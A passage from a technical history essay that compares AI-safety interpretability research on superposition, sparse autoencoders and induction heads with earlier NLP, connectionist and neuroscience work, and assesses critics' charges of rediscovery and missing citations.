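The 1/3 is the average square of a random number between 0 and 1. The third arrangement produces errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability *p*<sup>2</sup>. Each output is then off by the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6.

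If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, storing both becomes the best of the three arrangements once *p* falls below 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. At that point the best length for the second feature's vector jumps from 0 to 1. Elhage and colleagues call such a jump a phase change, and found it in trained networks as well as in their calculations. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, who solved the case without biases exactly, found a fourth arrangement, in which two features that are both common and important point in nearly the same direction.

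In larger networks, the same authors measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

*D*<sub>*i*</sub> = |*W*<sub>*i*</sub>|<sup>2</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*Ŵ*<sub>*i*</sub> · *W*<sub>*j*</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Here *Ŵ*<sub>*i*</sub> is *W*<sub>*i*</sub> scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature *i* itself. For the pentagon, this gives 1/(1 + 2 × 0.309<sup>2</sup> + 2 × 0.809<sup>2</sup>) = 2/5, as expected for five features in two dimensions. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this tidy geometry was partly a quirk of the toy model.

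They took an upper limit on superposition from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are 0. A standard result there is that recovering *n* numbers, of which at most *k* are not 0, takes at least on the order of

*m* ≥ *k* log(*n*/*k*)

measurements. They proved that the result applies to their network if it recovers its inputs accurately enough and *W* meets a technical condition. About *pn* features are active at a time, so *k* is roughly *pn*, and the condition becomes *m* ≥ −*np* log *p*, up to a constant. The number of features a network can hold therefore grows only in proportion to its dimensions, but it grows quickly as features get rarer. If each feature is active in one input out of 1,000 instead of one in 100, the limit on their number rises nearly sevenfold.

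In a final experiment, the network had to calculate the absolute value of each feature as well as store the features. Two ReLU neurons can calculate an absolute value exactly, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), so 40 neurons could handle 20 features this way. When trained on 100 sparse features with 40 neurons, the network learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 features, with several features sharing each neuron.

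Much of "Toy Models of Superposition" was new. Smolensky had also computed with overlapping vectors, but he designed the operations himself. In the toy models, superposition emerged from ordinary training, and Elhage and colleagues could check it because they had chosen the features. Arora and colleagues had done something closer, and had arguably already demonstrated superposition in a trained system, since they knew the true components of their made-up word. But they had forced two words to share one vector, whereas Elhage and colleagues left the network free to drop features and worked out when it would store them instead.

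Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the main results of "Toy Models of Superposition". The paper stated that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Whom they credited

The safety community's citations on this subject improved in stages. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues used "superposition" for the way a network might spread a feature, such as a car detector, over neurons that also have other functions. They wrote, without citing anyone, that disentanglement researchers were essentially studying how to avoid this, but mostly looked for known features in generative models. Casper replied that this description fit most disentanglement papers but not all, and that it was not clear why it mattered.

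The first version of *Toy Models*, from September 2022, credited earlier work much more generously. Elhage and colleagues wrote that "feature superposition isn't a novel idea" and connected it to compressed sensing, Thorpe's codes and Bengio's review. They discussed at some length what neuroscientists mean by a distributed representation, and acknowledged that they might have missed a term in that literature out of ignorance.

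*Toy Models of Superposition* cited two papers as previous work that had speculated about superposition, *Zoom In* and the same team's paper on the softmax linear unit. The team said they knew of two separate origins of the idea in neural networks. One was the hypothesis in *Zoom In*, and the other was a 2019 paper by Brian Cheung and colleagues about storing several whole models in one set of weights, which is a different kind of superposition. The 57 references did not include Arora and colleagues, who had used the same word for nearly the same idea six years earlier, or Hinton's chapter, Smolensky or van Gelder.

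Readers wrote in, and the authors revised the text.

| Earlier work | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues on word senses | Absent | The earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that the authors know of |
| Thorpe on neural codes | Cited, with his coloured shapes | Unchanged |
| Disentanglement | Bengio's review and three methods | A longer comparison |
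| Compressed sensing | A section, and a proof in an appendix | Unchanged |
| Sparse coding | Mentioned in passing as the standard way to find the features | A section of its own, with the classic algorithms |

Elhage and colleagues also added a section called "Additional Connections" for other links that readers had pointed out, and said they didn't understand this work well enough to review it in detail. In the acknowledgements, they thanked Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan for referring them to related work they had "originally missed".

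A commenter on the forum post *alternative models of superposition* makes another such link, to hyperdimensional computing. Researchers in that field build data structures from long random vectors, which are nearly at right angles to one another. They combine the vectors by adding and binding them, much as Smolensky did.

The accusation of a missing citation was right about Arora, as the authors in effect agreed, but wrong about compressed sensing, at least for this paper. The critic who complained in 2023 that Anthropic's researchers should build on compressed sensing and frames overlooked that they had partly done so the year before. The first version also weakens any suggestion that they presented the general idea as their own, because they disclaimed it on the first pages. However, the only interpretability papers they credited with it were from their own group.

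### Is superposition entanglement under another name?

Casper's heading for this case equated polysemanticity and superposition with entanglement. The first two concepts need separate treatment.

In a layer with two neurons, feature 1 might set both neurons to 0.707, while feature 2 sets the first to 0.707 and the second to −0.707. Both neurons respond to both features, so they are polysemantic, and a disentanglement researcher would call the representation entangled. But there are only two features in two dimensions, and their directions are at right angles, so anyone who knows the directions can read off both features without error. Rotating the axes by 45° gives each feature its own axis.

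The first case only requires finding the right axes, but no rotation gives the pentagon's five features separate axes in a plane, so separating them requires more dimensions. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* makes the same distinction. It gives three ways a neuron can respond to unrelated concepts without superposition, one of which is that the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons.

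Casper is therefore nearly right about the polysemantic neuron, which is roughly an entangled dimension. He is wrong about superposition, which is one possible cause of entanglement. Arora's work on word senses and Thorpe's work on codes are closer precedents for superposition, and Casper mentions both.

Elhage and colleagues defend the distinction on other grounds. They say a layer has a "privileged basis" if something about the network makes its individual axes special. An activation function such as ReLU does this because it acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. They argue that disentanglement researchers usually start from representations with no special axes and try to impose some, whereas circuits researchers start from neurons, many of which already respond cleanly to one feature, and try to explain the exceptions.

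This is a fair account of the neurons in an image classifier, but it doesn't cover everything the same authors study. They say that word embeddings and the vectors a transformer passes from layer to layer have no privileged basis. The main toy model doesn't have one either. Rotating its hidden vector *h* by a matrix *O*, which replaces *W* with *OW*, doesn't change the output, because (*OW*)<sup>T</sup>(*OW*) = *W*<sup>T</sup>*W*. In all of these cases the researcher has to find the right directions without help from the architecture, which is the difficulty Locatello and colleagues had analysed in 2019. Even then, the two problems differ in the number of features. Disentanglement research often assumes that a few important factors explain the data, whereas superposition matters when there are a great many rare ones.

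Elhage and colleagues make this last point too, and it is a better defence than the one about bases. It also suggests how their work could be useful in the older field. If generative models hold many rare features in superposition, that might partly explain why disentangling them has been so hard. Elhage and colleagues raised this possibility but had not investigated it.

### Two meanings of "distributed"

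In May 2023, Olah wrote an informal note responding to repeated questions about how superposition related to the older idea of distributed representations. He argued that the older term covers two strategies. In composition, a network represents an object by combining independent features, as in Thorpe's eight-neuron code. In superposition, it represents more things than it has neurons, as in the four-neuron code. Thorpe's names put his codes on a single scale from local to distributed, but Olah thought the codes differed in two separate ways.

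He also argued that the two strategies compete. Four binary neurons have sixteen possible patterns. Four features that can occur in any combination use all sixteen. If only one thing is present at a time, the same patterns can represent sixteen things.

In between, the limit depends on how many features can be active together. Ten on-off neurons have 1,024 possible patterns, which is enough for ten features that combine freely, or for 44 if no more than two are active at once. This only counts patterns, and a network would also need some way to read them.

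Olah warned that he might have missed earlier statements of the distinction, wrote that he didn't "mean to make any claim of novelty", and asked readers for references. Much of it is in the connectionist texts. Van Gelder had already distinguished breaking an item into features from superposition, and had argued that people confused the two. Hinton and colleagues had described the trade-off for coarse coding, in which units that respond to a wider range locate one thing more precisely but make it harder to tell several things apart. Olah states the trade-off more generally with a counting argument. He names Thorpe in the note, but not Hinton, Smolensky or van Gelder.

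Olah's claim that maximal superposition is possible only without composition also needs some care. Two of the four neurons could encode the colour in binary and the other two the shape. This code uses all sixteen patterns and still represents every picture as a colour combined with a shape. It works because a picture has only one colour, so the four colours never have to appear together. Superposition competes with features occurring at the same time, and Olah says much the same later in the note, where he discusses mixtures of the two strategies.

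None of the four charges fits this note well. Olah restated an old distinction in new terms, but he said the distinction might be old and linked the new terms to the older term. A reader who knows only "superposition" would learn from the note to search for "distributed representation" as well, which is most of what Casper wanted.

### Curved features

Tim Davidson's complaint about curved surfaces concerned the shape of features rather than their number. If a feature is a direction, it can only be stronger or weaker, but some properties need more structure. Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday, for example, so the days of the week naturally form a circle, which needs at least two dimensions. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found circles of this kind for days and months in several language models.

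Davidson was right that the general idea is old. Coarse coding almost always produces a curve when its units respond by degrees. Suppose that three units respond most strongly to positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and half as strongly to a neighbouring position. Position 0 gives the activations (1, 0.5, 0), position 1 gives (0.5, 1, 0.5) and position 2 gives (0, 0.5, 1). The midpoint between the first and the last is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which differs from the activations for position 1, so the path from position 0 to position 2 bends.

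The charge of rediscovery is harder to sustain, because the idea was already known in the community. In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues referred readers to an appendix on how their view of features as directions fits with features as multidimensional manifolds.

Later work at Anthropic made the link to neuroscience explicit. In 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line of text. They found that the model represents the number of characters in the line so far as a position on a curve that spans only a few dimensions. Families of features cover this curve, and each feature is active over its own range of counts. They compared these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. The ranges of neighbouring features overlap, so this is also coarse coding as Hinton and colleagues described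 it in 1986.

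## Sparse word vectors and sparse autoencoders

If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, the features are mixed together in its activations, and researchers have to separate them to study them. In late 2022, safety-motivated researchers began doing this with sparse autoencoders, which soon became one of their main tools. Sparse autoencoders are based on sparse coding, which NLP researchers had been applying to word vectors since at least 2015.

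### How sparse coding works

Sparse coding writes a vector *x* as a weighted sum of a few elements from a large collection, called a dictionary. If the dictionary elements are the columns of a matrix *D*, and *a* is the list of weights, the method looks for the weights that minimise

‖*x* − *Da*‖<sup>2</sup> + λ Σ<sub>*k*</sub> |*a*<sub>*k*</sub>|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the total absolute size of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly 0. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

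For example, let *x* be (1.2, 1.6), let λ be 1, and let the dictionary contain (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8).

| Weights | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.6, 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

The first two sets of weights both rebuild *x* exactly, but the one that uses a single element has a lower loss. The third has the lowest loss, although it rebuilds *x* at only three quarters of its true length. The L1 penalty always shrinks weights in this way, which later caused problems.

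In practice the dictionary is unknown too, so the algorithm has to learn it from many vectors. It usually alternates between improving the weights and improving the dictionary. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field popularized the method in the 1990s as a model of how the visual cortex represents images.

### Word vectors with readable dimensions

People usually can't interpret the individual dimensions of a word vector. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) used sparse coding to produce dimensions that people could interpret. They converted each 300-number GloVe vector, a widely used kind of word vector, into 3,000 numbers, 91% of which were 0. They wanted the new vectors to be closer to the features that NLP engineers used to choose by hand, and one version contained only 0s and 1s.

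They tested the result with a task called word intrusion. Judges see four words that score high on one dimension and a fifth that scores low on it, and pick the odd one out. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". If the dimension has a clear meaning, the intruder is easy to spot. Three judges averaged 57% on the original vectors and 71% on the sparse ones, where guessing would give 20%. The sparse vectors also worked better as inputs to standard language tasks, averaging 75.2 against 71.0 for the originals.

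*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) replaced this procedure with an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its own input. It passed a 300-number word vector through a hidden layer of 1,000 units and rebuilt the vector as a weighted sum of the active units' directions. Apart from the penalty, this design is almost identical to the one safety researchers adopted five years later.

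The SPINE penalty has two parts. The first applies when a unit's average activation is too high, but a unit could avoid it by being half on for every word. The second therefore adds *z*(1 − *z*) for every activation *z*, which the network keeps between 0 and 1. A unit with an activation of 0.5 on each of four words adds 0.25 to the penalty per word, whereas a unit with activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0 has the same average but adds nothing.

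Crowdworkers found the intruder for 68% of SPINE's dimensions when the autoencoder started from GloVe vectors, compared with 28% for dimensions from the method of Faruqui and colleagues and 23% for the original vectors. Faruqui and colleagues had reported 71% for their method, but they tested the dimensions on which words varied most, while Subramanian and colleagues drew theirs at random. The scores can therefore be compared only within each paper.

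*Word Equations* (2020) continued this line of work by expressing words as sums of other words and grammatical markers. Its equation for "carbon" starts with 0.79 × "nitrogen" and includes 0.3 × "fossil" and 0.073 × "greenhouse".

### Dictionary learning inside a transformer

All of these methods work on vectors that are the same in every sentence. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the activations of BERT, a 12-layer transformer, which change with the context. They proposed that each activation vector is a "sparse linear superposition" of elements they called transformer factors, and illustrated the idea with the ordinary word vector for "apple". The largest named element in that vector stands for mobile phones and IT, with a weight of 0.22, followed by fruit with 0.16, and organisms and desserts with smaller weights.

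They learned one dictionary for all the layers and looked for the text that activated each factor most. At the bottom of the network, one factor responded to the word "left" in any sense. By layer 4 it responded almost only to the verb, as in "the mob eventually left". A classifier given only this factor's activation scored 96.5 out of 100 at identifying whether "left" was a verb, against 96.3 for a copy of BERT trained specially to label parts of speech. Another factor responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as inches followed by centimetres. The share of its top 200 activations that fitted this pattern rose from zero in layer 6 to 95.5% in layer 10.

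Yun and colleagues also rewrote sentences to see what a factor was sensitive to. A factor for strings of adjectives scored 9.5 on an enthusiastic album review, 6.2 when they substituted neutral adjectives, and 0 on an unrelated sentence. All these tests change BERT's input, so they show what a factor responds to but not whether BERT uses it.

### The autoencoders of 2022 and 2023

In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, arrived at the same method while working on the problem of superposition. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes an experiment on artificial data. The team made each vector by adding a few directions from a set containing twice as many directions as the vectors had dimensions. They trained an autoencoder with an L1 penalty on the vectors alone. With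 a suitable penalty, its dictionary matched the true directions almost perfectly. This slightly surprised the team, who had thought the autoencoder might find other directions that rebuilt the vectors just as well. However, they also pointed to a textbook proof that L1 minimisation can recover such directions.

Their results on a small language model were inconclusive. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned different features from the model, whereas on the artificial data they learned matching features once they were large enough.

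Two teams took the method further in 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a project that Sharkey supervised, applied it to two small models called Pythia, with 70 million and 410 million weights. Their autoencoder is

*c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*)

*x*′ = *M*<sup>T</sup>*c*

and they trained it to minimise ‖*x* − *x*′‖<sup>2</sup> plus an L1 penalty on *c*. The rows of *M* are the dictionary. Faruqui and colleagues and Yun and colleagues had to search for the best weights for every vector, whereas an autoencoder calculates them in one step.

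Cunningham and colleagues used language models instead of human judges. GPT-4 described a feature after reading text that activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other text. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", and 0.57, for a feature that responded mainly to the number 5. In the early layers, the autoencoder's features scored well above single dimensions, random directions and two standard statistical methods on average. By layer 4 one of those methods, independent component analysis, did about as well, and in the last layer the autoencoder had almost no advantage.

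Cunningham and colleagues also intervened on the model. Given a story in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone, the model should predict "Bob". They ran the model on the same story with Vanessa in place of Bob, then copied feature activations from that run into the original one. They added only the change in each feature, so that the autoencoder's reconstruction errors would not disturb the rest of the activation. Copying a few features moved the predictions toward "Vanessa" more efficiently than copying the same number of principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They also removed a feature for apostrophes, which mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as one would expect if the model uses the feature to complete words like "let's".

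The reconstruction was far from perfect. Replacing the activations in one layer of the smaller model with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

The other team, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on activations from 8 billion data points, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

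### What was new

Causal tests are the clearest advance on the older papers. Faruqui and Subramanian could ask people about a dimension or give the vectors to a classifier, but a GloVe vector isn't part of a running network, so they couldn't change a dimension and measure the effect on the network's later computation. Yun and colleagues had a running network but didn't intervene on it.

Scale separates the newer work from the older work less clearly than it seems to. Cunningham and colleagues trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, far more than the 15,000 word vectors used for SPINE. But Yun and colleagues had already drawn 40 million vectors, 200 at each of 200,000 training steps. The BERT model they studied was also about as large as the Pythia models that Cunningham and colleagues used. Bricken and colleagues made the big increase in training data.

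Safety researchers applied an existing method, the sparse autoencoder, in a new setting. Subramanian and colleagues had built one for word vectors, and Yun and colleagues had shown that dictionary learning finds interpretable features inside a transformer. Using a sparse autoencoder on a transformer was therefore a smaller step than a reader who knew only the safety literature would have thought.

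### Whom they cited

The Conjecture team credited sparse coding to work in neuroscience and signal processing from 1996 onward and cited a recent paper on disentanglement, but they cited none of the NLP work.

Cunningham and colleagues cited Yun and colleagues and called their own approach similar. They said that a "limited number of previous works" had learned such dictionaries in pretrained models, which is fair if word vectors don't count as models. But they mentioned the visual cortex as the main other place where people had used similar methods. Word vectors are a much closer case, and they didn't cite Faruqui, Subramanian, or Arora and colleagues, whose paper had split word vectors into "atoms of discourse". Yun and colleagues name Faruqui and Arora in their introduction, so those two papers were easy to find.

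The charge of a missing citation holds against both papers, though less strongly against the later one. NLP researchers borrowed sparse coding itself from neuroscience, and safety researchers borrowed it again under its old name. Faruqui and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues both cite Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper and the same 2006 paper on faster algorithms, so "rediscovery" describes this history poorly. Olshausen also co-wrote the BERT paper.

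Anthropic's record is better. Its *Circuits Updates* (May 2023), a set of informal notes, named both Sharkey and Yun months before the team published its own results. However, it listed Yun's paper among other groups' progress on superposition "in the last few months", although the paper had been public since March 2021. Bricken and colleagues then wrote that they were building on a significant amount of earlier work applying dictionary learning to neural activations, and pointed to the disentanglement literature and other teams' interim reports.

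The critics' list of precedents is patchy too. Saphra and Wiegreffe call sparse encoding a longstanding interest of NLP interpretability and cite seven papers, including SPINE but not Faruqui or Yun. At least two of the seven are about other topics, namely sparse attention and choosing a small set of units to intervene on.

### Two lessons in the older papers

Missing citations matter more if the missing papers contain warnings, as SPINE did about the L1 penalty. Subramanian and colleagues found that an L1 penalty high enough to make the dimensions as coherent as SPINE's made the reconstruction worse. They suspected that this was because an L1 penalty pushes all activations towards 0, while their own penalty pushes them towards either 0 or 1.

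Safety researchers found this problem independently. In a later comment under the Conjecture post, Sharkey warned that the penalty probably makes autoencoders underestimate how active a feature is. A reader who had believed L1 penalties were exactly right then worked through the simplest case and found that, with the penalty, the best reconstruction of 2 is 3/2, as in the table above. Later designs avoid the problem in several ways. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes some that decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and others that keep a fixed number of features. SPINE would have been a reason to try alternatives to L1 sooner, though it would not have been conclusive in 2022 because its evidence came from word vectors and an automatic measure of coherence.

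The other lesson is that an interpretability method can score well even when there is nothing learned to find. NLP researchers found in 2018 and 2019 that this was true of probes, which can score well on random vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that standard measures of an autoencoder's quality were broadly similar for trained transformers and for transformers with random weights, across model sizes and layers.

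A likely explanation is that even a random network gives different words different activations. An autoencoder can then find a feature for "the" or for apostrophes, and a language model can describe it correctly, although the network has learned nothing about either. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that such scores do not necessarily distinguish what a network has learned from structure present before training.

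Cunningham and colleagues compared their features with random directions in a trained network, which doesn't rule out that an untrained network would give similarly interpretable features. Their interventions are less vulnerable to this objection. A network with random weights hasn't learned to predict an "s" after an apostrophe, so removing an apostrophe feature from it should not specifically weaken that prediction. Bricken and colleagues ran their method on a transformer with random weights in 2023. They found many features for single tokens but couldn't make sense of most of the others, and concluded that training had added structure. The 2025 result shows that the automatic scores in common use don't reliably reflect that difference.

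### Does anyone need the autoencoder?

Ravfogel suspects that many findings didn't need the autoencoder. Nobody has identified the work he was criticizing, so his suspicion can't count against any particular paper, but it can be tested by giving an autoencoder and a simpler method the same task. Several teams did this in 2025.

Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Potts and colleagues built AxBench, a benchmark that uses two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model to test methods for detecting whether a concept is present in a text and for making the model write about the concept. Difference in means was one of the best methods for detection and also one of the simplest. It averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. For steering the model's writing, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. Sparse autoencoders were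 not competitive on either task.

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes perform better when trained on an autoencoder's features instead of the raw activations. They used 113 classification datasets and included harder conditions where readable features might have helped, with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. The probes trained on autoencoder features did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage over a good set of ordinary probes.

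Gallifant and colleagues found that classifiers built on autoencoder features beat classifiers that used the model's activations at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added ordinary probes that could draw on every token in the text, much of the apparent advantage of the corresponding autoencoder probes went away. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare the two studies and caution that they differ in more than the baseline, so the baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

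In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes were better than probes on sparse autoencoder features at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were missing from the training data. The team said it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but keep them as one tool among several.

These results support Ravfogel's suspicion for tasks where the researcher already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. Some of the most damaging comparisons with older methods came from the community that had promoted sparse autoencoders, which makes that community look less insular. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, co-authored the study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

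More recent comparisons have had similar results, but the reason remains unclear. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark in which researchers edit a Llama model's activations to make it answer in a chosen language. The difference in means scored 84.5 when computed on raw activations and 42.3 on autoencoder features. But the two methods were applied at different layers, so the gap may not be entirely due to the autoencoder.

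It is also uncertain whether autoencoders find the true features when such features exist. In a test on artificial data with 128 known features, one design recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Researchers studying a real language model have no list of true features to check against, so they can't tell which setting is right.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that classification and steering are the wrong tests, because a probe can find only what somebody has thought to label, while an autoencoder may find something nobody was looking for. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that this kind of discovery is what the method is good for, and Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that a reusable set of features can still support it. The defence is reasonable, and Yun and colleagues had already given the same reason in 2021 for using dictionary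 learning on BERT, writing that probes could not reveal structures "beyond our prior knowledge".

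## Copy mechanisms and induction heads

Sparse autoencoders can find the features in a model's activations, but they don't show how the model computes with them. The safety community's best-known explanation of a computation inside a language model is of how it copies earlier text. A name that appears in a story, such as "Mrs Dursley", will probably appear again, and in 2021 researchers at Anthropic worked out how two attention heads can together copy it. NLP researchers had been building copying into their models by hand since the mid-2010s.

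Induction heads are not among Casper's five cases, nor are they mentioned in the accusations that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote. Induction heads are still worth comparing with older work, because even Saphra and Wiegreffe regard them as real progress.

### Models with a built-in way to copy

Early neural models for translation and summarisation chose each word from a vocabulary fixed before training, so they handled names and rare words badly. A copy mechanism let the model also copy words directly from its input.

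Part of the idea came from the Neural Turing Machine, which Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka of DeepMind described in 2014. It is a network attached to a memory, which is a table of vectors. To look something up, the network produces a search vector *k*, compares it with every row *M*<sub>*i*</sub> of the table, and reads a weighted average of the rows. The weights are

*w*<sub>*i*</sub> = exp(*β* sim(*k*, *M*<sub>*i*</sub>)) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*β* sim(*k*, *M*<sub>*j*</sub>))

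where sim measures how similar two vectors are, and a larger *β* concentrates the weight on the best match. Graves and colleagues called this content-based addressing, because the network finds a row by what it contains. The network could also shift its weights along the table, which allowed it to find one row by content and then read the next.

They tested this combination on an associative recall task. The network was given a list of short binary patterns, then one of those patterns again, and had to produce the pattern that came after it in the list. They found that the trained network looked up the repeated pattern by content and then moved one place along. It had learned to complete A B ... A with B, which is what an induction head does.

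In 2015 Oriol Vinyals, Meire Fortunato and Navdeep Jaitly introduced pointer networks, which use attention weights as the output. The model selects an item from its input instead of from a vocabulary. They used it for problems where the possible answers depend on the input, such as finding which points in a set form its outer boundary.

Text requires both copied words and new ones. Abigail See, Peter Liu and Christopher Manning combined the two in the pointer-generator network (2017), which summarises news articles. Its probability for the next word *w* is

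*P*(*w*) = *g* *P*<sub>vocab</sub>(*w*) + (1 − *g*) Σ<sub>*i*: *x*<sub>*i*</sub> = *w*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub>

The first term is the ordinary prediction from the vocabulary. The second adds up the attention *a*<sub>*i*</sub> on every position in the article where the word *w* occurs. The model calculates a new *g*, between 0 and 1, for each word to set how much it generates and how much it copies.

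Suppose an article says "Okafor beat Lindqvist, although Okafor was injured", and the summary so far reads "Lindqvist lost to". The name "Okafor" is not in the vocabulary, which gives "him" a probability of 0.3. If *g* is 0.4 and the model puts attention of 0.5 and 0.3 on the two occurrences of "Okafor", then

*P*(Okafor) = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.48

*P*(him) = 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.12

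The model can therefore produce a name that its vocabulary doesn't contain.

CopyNet, which Jiatao Gu and colleagues had published a year earlier, went further by including what they called a selective read. If the last word it produced also occurs in the source text, CopyNet retrieves the internal state it computed for that word in the source and uses it to choose the next word. After copying "Rio" from "Rio de Janeiro", it has the information it needs to continue with "de".

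### A cache of what came next

CopyNet and the pointer-generator network copy from a separate source text. In 2016 two teams applied the same idea to language models, which can copy only from the preceding text.

Stephen Merity and colleagues let a recurrent language model point to recent words. The model divides its attention between those words and an added slot, the sentinel. The attention on the sentinel is *g* in the formula above, so the model relies on its vocabulary when no recent word fits.

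Edouard Grave, Armand Joulin and Nicolas Usunier proposed the neural cache, which is simpler and closer to an induction head. As the model reads, the cache stores the model's state *h*<sub>*i*</sub> after each word, together with the word that came next, *x*<sub>*i*+1</sub>. To predict a word, it compares the current state *h*<sub>*t*</sub> with all the stored ones:

*P*<sub>cache</sub>(*w*) ∝ Σ<sub>*i* < *t*: *x*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *w*</sub> exp(*θ* *h*<sub>*t*</sub> · *h*<sub>*i*</sub>)

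The number *θ* controls how strongly the cache favours close matches. In "Mrs Dursley met Mrs", the model's state after the second "Mrs" resembles its state after the first, which is stored with the word "Dursley", so the cache predicts "Dursley". The cache then mixes this prediction with the model's own. It can be added to a trained model without further training.

The cache improved recurrent language models, which suggests that the models made poor use of repetition on their own. Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues investigated this in 2018 by changing and removing parts of the text that an LSTM language model had read. They found that the LSTM could copy words from nearby text unaided, and that a neural cache mainly helped it copy from further back. NLP interpretability researchers were therefore already studying how language models copy from context, though in networks without attention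 heads.

### What the BERT studies found

Transformers have no separate copying component, but their attention heads can do similar work. In 2019 three teams published studies of what individual heads attend to.

Kevin Clark and colleagues examined the 144 heads of BERT. Four heads put more than half of their attention, on average, on the previous token, and five others did the same with the next token. Some heads instead linked words by grammatical relation, such as the object of a verb to the verb.

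Olga Kovaleva and colleagues sorted BERT's attention patterns into five types, including attention to neighbouring tokens, and found the same few types in many heads. Switching off certain heads sometimes improved BERT's performance on a task.

Elena Voita and colleagues found heads in translation models that attend to a neighbouring position, follow grammatical relations, or attend to rare words. They then removed heads during further training, and in one model cut 38 of the 48 encoder heads with almost no loss of translation quality. The specialised heads tended to be removed last.

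By the end of 2019, researchers knew that previous-token heads existed in more than one kind of transformer. These studies described which positions the heads attend to, but did not explain how later parts of the model use the information the heads retrieve.

### How two heads copy together

An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector at each position. The attention score from one position to another depends on the dot product of the first position's query with the second position's key. A softmax turns these scores into attention weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

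In a one-layer model, a key contains information only about its own token and that token's position. A head at the second "Mrs" in "Mrs Dursley met Mrs" therefore can't detect that "Dursley" came after an earlier "Mrs". It can only use patterns learned in training about which words tend to follow "Mrs".

Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models copy in this cruder way. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be copying heads, which attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and make them more likely. These heads make characteristic mistakes because where a head attends is determined separately from what it outputs. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely.

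Two layers make a better method possible. On a sequence A B ... A, it has four steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at B attends to A and adds information about A to the vector at B. That vector now records "preceded by A" as well as B itself.
2. At the second A, an induction head in the second layer forms a query that represents A. Its keys represent the token before each position, which the first head has supplied.
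3. The query matches the key at B, so the induction head attends to B.
4. The induction head copies B from that position into the prediction, which makes B more likely to come next.

Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the first head's output changes the second head's keys.

In "Mrs Dursley met Mrs", only the position of "Dursley" has "Mrs" before it. If that match scores 5 and the other three positions score 0, the head puts e<sup>5</sup>/(e<sup>5</sup> + 3), or 98%, of its attention on "Dursley". In a 100-token text with one match, the same scores would put only 60% of the attention on the match, which would have to score about 8 to get 97%. An induction head therefore needs a larger gap between matching and non-matching scores in longer texts. If nothing matches, the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start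 of the text and do almost nothing.

The main evidence in 2021 came from one two-layer model without feedforward layers. Elhage and colleagues showed that the induction heads' weights had the mathematical properties that matching and copying require. They also gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so the usual statistics about which words follow which could not help. The induction heads still attended to the right positions.

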